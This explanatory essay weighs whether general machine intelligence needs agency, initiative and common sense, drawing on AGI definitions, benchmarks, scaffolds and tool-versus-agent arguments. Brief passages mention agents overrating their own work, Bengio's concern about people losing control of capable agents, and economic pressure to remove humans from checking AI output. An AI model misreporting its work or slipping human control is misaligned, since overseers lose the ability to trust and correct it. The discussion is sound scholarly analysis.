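# Does general machine intelligence require agency, initiative and common sense?

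## General intelligence, productivity and the traits in question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could match people across most kinds of thinking, unlike a chess program, which matches them at only one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace a person at almost any stage of an operation. In the 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence*, the editors also wanted such systems to have a degree of self-understanding and "autonomous self-control". The question of whether a machine has to direct itself to count as generally intelligent is therefore nearly as old as the term.

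Intelligent people are not always productive. Many offices have someone who can solve any problem she is given but gets little done because she waits to be given one. Productivity is the value of output per unit of input, such as an hour of work, so a slower colleague who seeks out missing facts and knows when to stop polishing may well be more productive. Whether a machine needs such traits to be generally intelligent is a separate question from whether it needs them to be productive, and it is easy to answer one with evidence that bears only on the other.

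Whether general intelligence requires agency, initiative and common sense depends partly on what "general intelligence" means. It could mean only the ability to learn and reason across many unlike problems, or it could also include starting tasks unaided. Experiments can't settle that by themselves, though some reasons for choosing a definition are better than others. A separate question is whether a system without these traits could do economically useful work with nobody helping it. A machine that answered every question correctly but never began anything might count as generally intelligent, but a firm that bought it would still need somebody to think of the questions. Payroll software pays thousands of people every month with neither general intelligence nor initiative, so some useful work doesn't need the traits, but how much paid work does is disputed.

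### The traits in one office job

Suppose a client emails a small research firm to ask for a ten-page summary of the client company's year for its board. The brief gives last year's revenue as £4.2 million. The attached accounts show £2.4 million, so somebody has swapped two digits. This year's revenue is £2.6 million. The brief also gives no deadline.

An analyst with only reasoning ability could take the brief's figure, do every sum correctly, and still tell the board that revenue had fallen by 38 percent when it had risen by 8 percent.

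Common sense is the everyday knowledge of how things and people behave that lets someone fill in what the client left unsaid. A board paper is for a meeting with a date, and directors want their papers some days ahead, so there is a deadline even though the brief doesn't state one. A client who had lost more than a third of its revenue would probably have mentioned it.

Agency is the capacity to pursue a goal over many steps, choosing actions and adjusting to results. The analyst opens the accounts and drafts the charts. When one spreadsheet won't load, the analyst gets the numbers another way and keeps working until the ten pages are written.

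Practical judgement is the ability to decide well, in a particular case, what matters, what is good enough, when to ask and when to stop. It is worth emailing the client about the missing deadline but not about the choice of typeface. She could correct the revenue figure silently, correct it and say so, or wait for an answer before continuing. Most people would correct it and say so, but waiting would be wiser if she also had reason to distrust the accounts.

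Initiative is starting useful work that nobody specified, including finding the problem and choosing the goal. After spotting the swapped digits, the analyst wonders whether last quarter's report, which the client already has, contains the same mistake. She checks, finds it, and drafts a correction.

Discussions of "autonomous" AI often conflate agency with initiative. An assistant that carried every assigned goal through to the end would have plenty of agency but little initiative, because it would still depend on someone to assign its goals.

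### Two families of definition

The many definitions of AGI do not all measure the same thing. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts the prominent ones by what each counts as an achievement into five families, plus the position of those who refuse to measure AGI at all. The two families most relevant to the traits above are definitions that list cognitive abilities and definitions based on work.

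Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed list in *A Definition of AGI*. They count a machine as AGI if it matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results by working out which scores rise and fall together. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that a standard version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and made ten machine domains from the rest. Each domain is worth ten points, and 100 points means AGI.

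| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From decoding words to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Novel problems, planning, reading other minds | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information | 2 | 4 |
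| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Common sense accounts for two of the hundred points, and GPT-4 already earned both. The sample questions are of the kind "What happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete?" The analyst has to apply what she knows, such as that board meetings have dates, without being prompted, which is a different and probably harder task. Planning accounts for one point, and the sample task is to plan a two-week trip to three cities under a list of constraints, so the question includes the goal. Adaptation, the ability to work out an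 unstated rule from feedback, accounts for another point, which GPT-5 did not earn.

Initiative is not on the list, probably because the list is based on ability tests. An examiner gives test-takers the problems, so their scores could hardly measure a talent for finding problems.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also list ten abilities, and their list is closer to the office example. It includes executive functions (planning, holding back an impulse, switching approach) and metacognition, a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. They distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, which they call its propensities, and they leave propensities off the list for separate study. Initiative looks at least partly like a propensity. An analyst who could have checked last quarter's report, but never checks anything unless told to, has no gap in her abilities.

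The other family of definitions is based on work. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", which makes autonomy part of the definition. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains this as doing the work without a human directing every action. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) describes a person handing over a whole objective and the system working out what information it needs, which tools to use and how to check the answer. Both readings describe agency but not initiative, because a person still supplies the goal. OpenAI seems content with that division, writing in *built for broad benefit* that a "key long-term role for people will be deciding what is worth doing".

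The other half of the definition, "most economically valuable work", may require initiative, though. Founders, research directors and senior partners are paid largely for deciding what to do. A system that couldn't make those decisions would have to qualify on the remaining work alone. Whether it could depends on how much of the economy consists of such decisions, and the Charter gives no way to measure that.

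OpenAI has not kept to one wording either. Another of its pages, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, uses the phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is closer to the cognitive family and does not mention autonomy or work. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), kept AGI as the mission but did not define it. Other definitions mix the families. Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He points out that this excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. Some researchers avoid the choice by grading capability and autonomy separately.

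Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately keep the two families separate. They use a second term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, and they do not present their score as a direct predictor of automation. They reject an economic test of intelligence because the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. That seems a sound objection to using earnings as a measure. It does not count against the Charter's test, because no phone comes close to outperforming people across most work, as that test requires.

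### Benchmarks, agents and scaffolds

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 240 freelance projects, each with a client's brief, input files and the work that a professional delivered. The Hendrycks battery is a looser collection of task descriptions with examples. Anyone may grade a system on them by hand, so two careful graders could arrive at different totals.

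A language model on its own takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It can't open the client's accounts. To make an AI agent, developers run the model in a loop with tools, using software called a scaffold. The scaffold sends the model a goal, some instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with an action, such as a command to read the accounts file. The scaffold carries out the command and returns the result, and the model chooses its next action. This repeats until the model signals that the job is finished or the budget runs out.

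Scaffolds can do much more than pass messages. In a later round of tests on the freelance projects, reported in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the testers used Claude Code and Codex CLI, two scaffolds that programmers work with every day. They added a tool that takes a screenshot, clicks or types, and takes another screenshot. They also added a second agent to critique the work, because the worker agents tended to overrate their own output.

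The setup matters more in some cases than in others. In the first round, GPT-5 completed 1.7 percent of the projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8 percent when it operated a screen, but that is roughly four projects against two, too small a difference to rely on. The gap was larger for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's 2026 flagship, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 percent under the standard setup, and the same model scored 99.9 percent under one that let it keep its own reasoning from move to move, Business Standard reported.

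This makes it hard to say what has the traits. If a critic agent catches the swapped digits, the judgement could be credited to the system or to the engineer who thought of adding a critic. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often can't separate the components. Doing so is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator, and they concede the oddity.

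### One model, two percentages

GPT-5 has a result from each family, with 57 percent on the Hendrycks battery and 1.7 percent on the Remote Labor Index. These percentages are on different scales, so they don't show that GPT-5 is more than halfway to general intelligence yet almost useless.

GPT-5's score of 57 percent adds up points across domains, with partial credit, so strong domains offset weak ones. It got ten points for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are a choice. Counting memory storage double would lower the score for the same answers to 52 percent. The 1.7 percent is the share of projects that passed, and each project passes or fails as a whole. Three evaluators vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's, so a floor plan with one room in the wrong place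 can get no credit even if the rest is good.

The battery and the projects also use different human baselines. The battery's baseline is a well-educated adult, while each project's is a specialist in that trade, such as an architect for the floor plan or an animator for the advertisement. A well-educated adult with a near-perfect battery score would presumably fail most of the projects too, having never learned skills such as modelling a ring in 3D. Without a project score for such a person, we can't tell how much of the gap between 57 and 1.7 is specific to machines.

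GPT-5 was also a somewhat different system in the two cases. It answered the battery's questions in its ordinary "Auto" mode but worked on the projects as an agent inside a scaffold.

The low figure doesn't measure a lack of initiative, either. Mazeika and colleagues took their briefs from the professionals who had done the jobs, edited them so that each project was self-contained, and left out work that involved dealing with a client. In the office example, they would have supplied the deadline and perhaps corrected the revenue figure before any agent saw the brief. They attributed many of the failures to agents' inability to check their own work and fix mistakes, especially where checking meant looking or listening. Poor judgement might explain part of that inability, and weak visual processing surely explains part of it, since GPT-5 scored four points out of ten in that area.

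Given this pair of numbers, the battery score can't be used to forecast how many commissions a model will finish. The pair can't show how the two scores move together as models improve, and the data needed to show that are still missing. The best result on the freelance projects has since risen to 15.8 percent, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety, but in August 2026 the project page that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still listed battery scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

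## The view that general intelligence includes agency and common sense

Some psychologists, biologists and computer scientists think that a test battery like that of Hendrycks and colleagues leaves part of general intelligence untested. Some of their reasons support including goal-setting, while others support including only common sense.

### Intelligence as success in an environment

The psychologist Robert Sternberg (1984) defined intelligent behaviour as purposely adapting to the real-world surroundings that matter in one's life, reshaping them, or choosing new ones. People usually adapt, but someone whose job doesn't suit her values or talents may try to change the job and, if that fails, look for another. Sternberg later called this successful intelligence, the ability to achieve one's goals in life, given one's sociocultural context, by building on strengths and making up for weaknesses.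 *The Augmented Theory of Successful Intelligence* (Sternberg, 2019) expanded "achieve" to "formulate, strive for, and, to the extent possible, achieve". The earlier versions already required something like agency, but initiative became explicit only with the addition of "formulate".

Sternberg was writing about people. Applied to machines, his definition gives this argument:

- Intelligence is the ability to choose goals and reach them by adapting to one's surroundings, changing them or leaving them.
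- A system that only answers the questions people set does none of this.
- So such a system has at most part of intelligence, however good its answers are.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is a definition, and Hendrycks and colleagues use a different one. They could agree that an answering machine lacks successful intelligence but deny that it lacks general intelligence. In Sternberg's favour, most definitions of intelligence mention adapting to one's surroundings. But adapting doesn't require choosing one's own goals, since a good interpreter constantly adapts to the goals of other people.

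The definition also has to separate ability from opportunity. A prisoner can't choose her surroundings and can change little about them, yet she is as intelligent as she was before her arrest. A language model that only answers questions may be in a similar position, since the same model can open and edit files once developers give it the tools to do so. Before concluding that it lacks an ability, we'd have to test it with the tools that ability requires.

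In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor split the idea of "superintelligence" into capability, meaning what a system can do, and power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. If shaping the environment were the measure of intelligence, a builder would become more intelligent by hiring a digger. Power also depends on what other people permit. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI to remain a tool under human control. A firm that followed their advice by refusing an AI agent access to its bank account would limit the agent's power without making it less capable. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they describe a long causal chain between gains in capability and effects on society, which is another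 reason not to infer one from the other.

People also separate intelligence from agency in everyday talk about talented people. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, ranked agency above intelligence in people, calling it "significantly more powerful and significantly more scarce". Osmani (2025), in *High Agency Matters*, quotes the remark and Karpathy's admission that he had got this wrong for decades, a mistake Osmani attributes to a culture that venerates IQ.

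Karpathy had a different complaint about machines. That October, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why he expected a decade of agents rather than a year of them. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger thezvi paraphrases him as answering that AI agents are like employees or interns who mostly can't do the work yet because they lack intelligence and context. By February 2026, Karpathy thought coding agents had basically started to work the previous December, and Willison (2026) quotes him praising their "long-term coherence and tenacity". Tenacity is a large part of agency, but it is not the same as initiative.

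Karpathy's remark about people, if anything, counts against Sternberg's definition. If agency is scarcer than intelligence, some intelligent people lack it, so intelligence can't include it. Karpathy's ranking of agency above intelligence is about getting things done, and even there it may hold only in some workplaces. In *Agency vs Intelligence*, a short forum thread, ArisC objected that Karpathy was generalising from start-ups and chaotic technology companies, and that intelligence matters more where established processes drive the results. ArisC gave no data, and Karpathy's remark is only an impression, so deciding between them would take studies of people's traits and earnings.

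### Goals of one's own

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, uses biology to make a more demanding version of the conceptual argument. He lists seven features of general intelligence: reasoning, problem solving, learning, using common-sense knowledge, setting and adjusting one's own goals, coping with ambiguous and ill-defined situations, and creating new representations of what one knows. He argues that only the first three lend themselves to formal procedures, and that AI research deals only with those three.

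Jaeger's argument about goals starts from the fact that organisms make themselves. A cell's metabolism produces its proteins and fats. The chemical conditions inside the cell let the proteins fold into working shapes, and some of those proteins sit in the membrane and control what enters and leaves, which maintains those conditions. Jaeger calls this self-manufacture, or autopoiesis. A cell that stops doing it dies, so staying alive is a goal that nobody had to give it, and that goal makes some things in its surroundings matter to it. An algorithm has nothing comparable at stake, since people can store, erase and reload it without affecting how it performs. Programmers supply its objective, its data and the computer it runs on, so any goals it pursues belong to somebody else. Jaeger concludes that an algorithm is not an agent and therefore lacks general intelligence.

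A bacterium swimming towards food has "agency" in this sense, even without thought or intention. Pursuing a goal over many steps is not enough, so software that worked for a month on a client's report would not have it. Jaeger grants software some autonomy, however, such as choosing among tasks without direct human intervention.

Jaeger's step from self-manufacture to general intelligence is weak. He argues that an organism needs all seven features to get to know its world, but a machine might not need the same ones. It is also unclear why a goal has to originate inside a system. The bacterium didn't choose to seek food, because natural selection built the mechanism that makes it do so. Jaeger could answer that a programmer has purposes and natural selection does not, but it is hard to see why this difference in the goal's origin would affect how well a system reasons about the goal or pursues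 it.

Much of the initiative that employers pay for starts from someone else's goal. Nobody told the analyst to check last quarter's report, but the check served the client, who wanted accurate papers for its board. On Jaeger's account, a program that thought of the same check would still be acting on someone's behalf, so his argument about the origin of goals doesn't rule out such a program.

He writes that algorithms may beat people at chess, scheduling or long proofs, but cannot compete in situations that call for choosing goals, using common sense on the spot or handling misleading information. This is a prediction about behaviour, so tests could refute it even if he is right that no algorithm has goals of its own.

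Jaeger also sets the strictest condition on what could replace the human traits. He thinks a computer simulation of self-manufacture would always be incomplete, and that AGI, if it ever comes, will come from a biological laboratory. He would consider a machine that did the same job by other means a mimic, though an employer would have little reason to care about that distinction.

### Problems that nobody has framed

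In a well-defined problem, the starting point, the goal and the possible steps between them are fixed, as in chess. Jaeger uses the statistician Leonard Savage's term "small world" for a world made up of such problems. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce, often ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and where someone has to define a problem before anyone can solve it. For example, the client emailed to ask for a ten-page summary but didn't mention that two digits were transposed, so whoever wrote the summary had to notice the error themselves.

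Defining a problem takes thought. Sternberg, in *successful intelligence*, includes two relevant processes among the basic components of intelligence: deciding which information in front of you matters for your purposes, and deciding which of your memories matter. The analyst does the first when she sees that a line in the accounts is relevant to the brief, and the second when she recalls how far in advance directors like to receive their papers.

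Together, these points make an argument that doesn't depend on Sternberg's definition or on biology. Many real problems have to be framed before they can be solved, and framing them is cognitive work. If a system needs a person to do that work every time, some of its apparent generality belongs to the person, and the system lacks part of general intelligence.

This argument makes a better case for necessity because it requires only the premise that general intelligence covers many different kinds of problems, which Hendrycks and colleagues broadly accept. Its proponents tend to claim that *most* real problems are unframed. The number of unframed problems matters a great deal for productivity, but a large and varied class of them is enough for the argument about generality.

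The argument supports including problem-framing, and much of practical judgement, in general intelligence, but it doesn't support including initiative. A consultant might never contact clients herself, yet when one calls to ask why profits are falling, she works out that the real problem is staff turnover. A machine could likewise have both abilities and never start anything unasked.

Jaeger goes further and claims that algorithms can't frame problems at all. To narrow a search you must know what is relevant, but finding that out is itself a search, which needs narrowing in turn, and so on without end. AI researchers call a version of this the frame problem. But Jaeger points out that bacteria escape the regress because they evolved mechanisms for telling food from poison. Training might similarly give a machine mechanisms for telling what matters in an email, and they wouldn't have to resemble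 human attention.

Jaeger replies that everything an algorithm processes is already well defined, because its data and its objective are formally specified. The email is well defined as a string of characters, but it doesn't follow that the client's request is well defined, and the system has to get the request right. Experiments can test whether trained models do.

### Reasoning outside prepared cases

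John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought that programs would need common sense. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), he proposed a program called the advice taker, which people could improve by telling it things instead of rewriting it. He said a program has common sense if it works out for itself a wide enough range of immediate consequences of what it already knows and what people tell it. For example, if a man at his desk at home wants to get to the airport, the program should conclude that he can walk to his car and drive there.

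Davis and Marcus, in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), showed how many tasks depend on common-sense knowledge. In the sentence "The city council refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," a reader knows that "they" means the council. If "feared" were changed to "advocated", "they" would mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so the reader has to rely on knowing how councils and demonstrators behave. Common sense also lets someone looking at a photograph of a kitchen infer that there is a table under the tablecloth. A robot waiter would need it to recognize that it shouldn't pour wine into a glass with a dead cockroach in it.

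Few texts mention cockroaches in wine glasses, and a waiter may never meet one. Davis and Marcus suspect that common sense consists largely of such cases, a "long tail" of facts that each come up very rarely but together come up all the time. That would explain a pattern they saw in AI research, where a system quickly becomes mediocre by handling the common cases and then improves more and more slowly. Their argument comes to this:

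- Reasoning needs premises, and outside prepared cases nobody can list in advance all the facts that a problem turns on.
- General intelligence has to work outside prepared cases.
- So it needs a broad stock of everyday knowledge and some way of finding the right piece.

This argument shows that common sense is necessary, at least for problems about the everyday world. A mathematics problem can state all its premises, so a system might do superb mathematics without knowing anything about cockroaches, but it wouldn't be generally intelligent. The argument doesn't establish how much common sense is enough. People's common sense fails fairly often, and nobody has fully defined it.

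In the discussion of McCarthy's paper, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel pointed out a gap in the last step by asking how a machine with millions of stored facts would pick out the few it needed as premises. This is Sternberg's second process, deciding which of the things you remember matter, so a large store of facts is not enough for common sense.

Davis and Marcus say that intelligent machines need not replicate human cognition directly. But a substitute for common-sense knowledge can look adequate until a case is slightly unusual. In June 2015 they gave Google Translate the sentence "The telephone is working", and it correctly chose the German verb for functioning. When they changed the subject to "The telephone on the desk", it chose the verb for labouring instead. The program had relied on which words tend to appear close together. This failure is far too old to count against today's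 language models, but it suggests testing them with cases that are rare but easy for a person.

The argument is weaker for useful work, and Davis and Marcus concede that partial success may be "extremely valuable" in a given application. A rough translation is often worth having even if it says a telephone is "labouring" instead of "working". This holds where mistakes do little harm, or where somebody can spot the rare failure and take over. But if a robot waiter handled 999 glasses in 1,000 correctly, the restaurant would still need somebody to check every glass.

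## The view that general intelligence can exist without those traits

Some researchers think a machine could solve a very wide range of problems and still depend on someone else to choose them. A good reference librarian works this way for much of the day. She can find out almost anything, but she waits until a reader asks. None of the proposals for such machines requires initiative, and some leave out agency as well, but almost all include common sense.

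### Intelligence as the ability to earn reward

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for a measure of intelligence that would work for people, dogs, robots and chatbots. They distilled a collection of experts' definitions into one sentence, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turned it into a formula.

An "agent" here is anything that chooses its next action based on what has happened so far, even a person pushing buttons. It takes turns with an environment, which sends back an observation and a reward, a number that measures how good the agent's situation is. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if she is right. Her guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation and the money is the reward. With fair coins she should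 always guess one head, but if two heads kept coming up, an intelligent player would change her guess.

An agent's score is:

> Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- μ is one environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history of play.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
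- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that μ gets in the sum. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.

A perfect performance adds 1/8 to the score in an environment that takes 3 bits to describe, but only 1/1,024 in one that takes 10. The score sums over infinitely many environments, so it can't weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test answers 10, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Different weights could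 reverse the ranking of two agents that are good at different things. Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can work out K, the length of the shortest description, for every environment.

Some comparisons are still clear. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does well in only one fairly complex environment. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well, and picks one at random one time in ten, scores higher.

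The formula builds in agency. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where an agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb without reward and collect a much larger one on the way down. An agent that looks only one step ahead never chooses to climb. But the formula doesn't build in initiative. Whoever designs the environment supplies the goal by determining what earns reward, and an agent that neglected the reward to pursue its own project would score lower. The agent does have to discover the goal, which is a little like working out what a client really needs, but it gets more frequent feedback than a client usually gives.

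Legg and Hutter wrote that something with no objective could perhaps be intelligent, but that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. That is a good reason to leave such a thing out of a measure of intelligence, but it doesn't show that the thing can't exist. Their requirement of an objective is also easy to meet. In an exam, the question can be the observation, the answer the action and the mark the reward, so a machine that only answers questions is already an agent in their sense, though it would do badly in environments that call for long projects.

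They give common sense a smaller role. In their view, dealing with a difficult problem immediately takes experience, while intelligence is the ability to learn as fast as the problem allows. A machine with a high score might initially know nothing about board papers.

### Capability and autonomy on separate scales

Legg and other Google DeepMind researchers later proposed grading AI systems by level. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares a system's performance with that of adults who have the relevant skill. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and an "exceptional" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. The paper also classifies systems as narrow or general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman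 but narrow. A competent AGI would have to reach the competent level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks.

Autonomy has its own scale:

| Level | The AI's role | The person's role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Does everything |
| 1 | Tool | Controls the task and hands over routine parts |
| 2 | Consultant | Calls on the AI for substantial work |
| 3 | Collaborator | Works as an equal, settling goals and tasks with the AI |
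| 4 | Expert | Gives guidance and feedback while the AI leads |
| 5 | Agent | Answers when the AI consults them |

More capable systems make the higher levels of autonomy feasible, but people still choose the level. Morris and colleagues note that developers might build an AGI and decide not to let it act alone. They would classify a system as an AGI by what it can do, whether or not anyone deploys it, so an AGI could be used only as a consultant. At the tool and consultant levels a person supplies the goals, and at the collaborator level the person and the machine set them together. It is less clear who supplies the goals at level 5, where the example is a personal assistant, which presumably still works for somebody.

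Rating capability and autonomy on separate scales doesn't prove that every combination of levels is possible. High capability with low autonomy looks easy to arrange if autonomy depends only on what a system is permitted to do, but much harder if a system must learn to act in order to become capable.

Morris and colleagues also don't separate general intelligence from all the traits. They call the ability to learn new tasks and to know when to ask a person for help "key prerequisites" for generality. On their account, the analyst draws on general intelligence when she emails about the missing deadline, but not necessarily when she checks last quarter's report without being asked.

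Their generality column has only two values. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) records that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise this, and the pair propose levels of generality instead in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). A graded scale suits this question better, because a machine that could do everything except find its own problems would be neither narrow nor fully general.

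### General ability spread over many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) thought that general ability could be spread across a large collection of AI services, such as language translation, rather than sit in a single machine. The forum LessWrong describes a service as doing a particular task and producing a limited result with capped time and resources. An agent with open-ended goals, by contrast, has no point at which its work is finished.

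Drexler argues that a collection of narrow AI services can be general if one of them develops new services. If people had to build each new service by hand, even a thousand of them would still be narrow. In his proposal, when an unfamiliar task comes up, people order a system for it, much as a factory orders a new machine tool. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a 2019 workshop, he says that automated service development *is* general intelligence.

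In this view, agents are one kind of product. A travel service could pursue a booking through many steps, change plans if a flight sold out, and stop once the traveller had her tickets. Its agency would be limited to that task. People set the goals, and Drexler adds that models of what people approve and disapprove of would help the services interpret those goals.

The research firm could order a service that compares every brief with the client's accounts, and it might never miss a swapped digit again. But somebody at the firm would first have to suspect that briefs and accounts sometimes disagree. If people always have to notice such problems, the general intelligence belongs to the people and the services together. Drexler might well accept this, since he was describing how a whole technology could develop. But it makes his proposal weaker support for the idea that a single machine could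 be generally intelligent without initiative.

### A machine that only answers

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a single machine with no goals, which they call Scientist AI, because they fear that people could lose control of very capable agents. They break agency into three components: intelligence, the ability to acquire and use knowledge; affordances, the actions open to a system; and goal-directedness, preferring one outcome to another. A chess program prefers winning to losing. Software that estimates how likely a photo is to show a cat has no such preference, unless its designers make one kind of mistake count double. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs all three components to be dangerous in the way they fear, so a designer can keep the intelligence and remove the other two.

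Scientist AI would have two parts. A *world model* generates theories that could explain the observations and gives each one a probability, favoring short theories that fit the data. An *inference machine* then estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is correct, averaging over the theories.

Suppose someone asks the machine whether last quarter's report also contains the swapped digits. An earlier error would be only 10 percent likely if the client mistyped the figure once, but 90 percent likely if the client copies its figures from a faulty template. If the world model gives these two theories probabilities of 75 and 25 percent, the answer is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 90, or 30 percent. That is high enough to justify a check, but the machine would calculate it only if someone asked.

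The user could ask a broader question, such as which documents are most likely to contain a related mistake. A good answer would put last quarter's report near the top. A machine without initiative could therefore do much of the thinking that initiative requires, and the person would only have to ask. Bengio and colleagues similarly think that probabilistic predictions could guide the design of scientific experiments without an agent to run them.

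Bengio and colleagues also warn that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent with some simple outside software. Like the scaffolds around language models, the software would run in a loop, querying Scientist AI for what an agent would do next to reach a certain goal and carrying out each answer. This hazard is also a good argument for separability, because adding the loop doesn't change the machine's knowledge or its ability to make inferences.

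Nobody has built the full system. Researchers had tried the inference methods only on short theories in particular domains, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet shown the methods could scale up. They also accept that many human tasks require agency. They claim that a machine could understand the world without acting in it, which is a much weaker claim than that it could do a person's job.

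### Why agents might beat tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argues that machines like these would be less intelligent than agents and lose to them in the market. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had proposed "tool AI" as a safer design. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, whereas an agent would take that route itself.

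The economic half of Gwern's argument is that customers want to reach their destination more than they want good directions, and that a tool leaves a person in the process as its slowest step. Suppose an AI works on a job for nine hours and a person spends one hour checking it. If a better AI does its part in six minutes, the job takes 66 minutes, 60 of them the person's. Speeding up the AI further would save at most six minutes, while removing the person would make the job eleven times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. As the AI improves, firms have more reason to remove the person, even if some quality is lost.

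People may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where human players use chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, Gwern writes, the humans' own mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who objects to relying on special-purpose software because the economy contains too many tasks and they keep changing. Drexler's service for developing services responds to this objection. But Bostrom also wanted software that could discover new tasks that need doing, and Drexler's scheme seems to leave that to people.

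Gwern's technical argument is that agents will be better even at pure inference, because learning and thinking involve many choices. A system can choose which part of an image to examine, how long to keep computing, which examples to study and which experiment to run next. Suppose a type of rope breaks at some unknown load below 100 kilograms. A learner that picks its own tests can try 50 kilograms, then 25 or 75, and keep halving the range until it finds the breaking point to within a kilogram, which takes seven tests. With loads somebody else picked at random, it would probably need a hundred or more.

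AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict moves from records of human games, which took it to about the level of a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that were not in those records. A program trained only on expert games doesn't learn to handle positions that experts never reach. Some of these programs responded badly to certain terrible strategies because no competent player had ever tried them.

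Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool. The agent can always decline to act and just give answers, and it does better wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and that it works for long enough that the gains from exploring outweigh the losses. He admits that agents can be harder to build and need more computing power to train, but expects their advantage to grow as tasks get harder.

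Events have mostly supported his economic argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that AI laboratories are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

### What it means to be outcompeted

Gwern calls reliance on tool AI an unstable equilibrium and expects the best tool to be no more intelligent than the best agent, and possibly much less. This comparison doesn't rule out a generally intelligent tool. If general intelligence means reaching some level across many kinds of problem, a tool could still qualify even if it reached that level later than an agent, or with more resources.

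His short proof can also support the opposing view. If an agent can decline to act and only answer questions, it presumably stays intelligent while doing so. In that case, general intelligence doesn't require acting at the time, although it may require having acted in the past.

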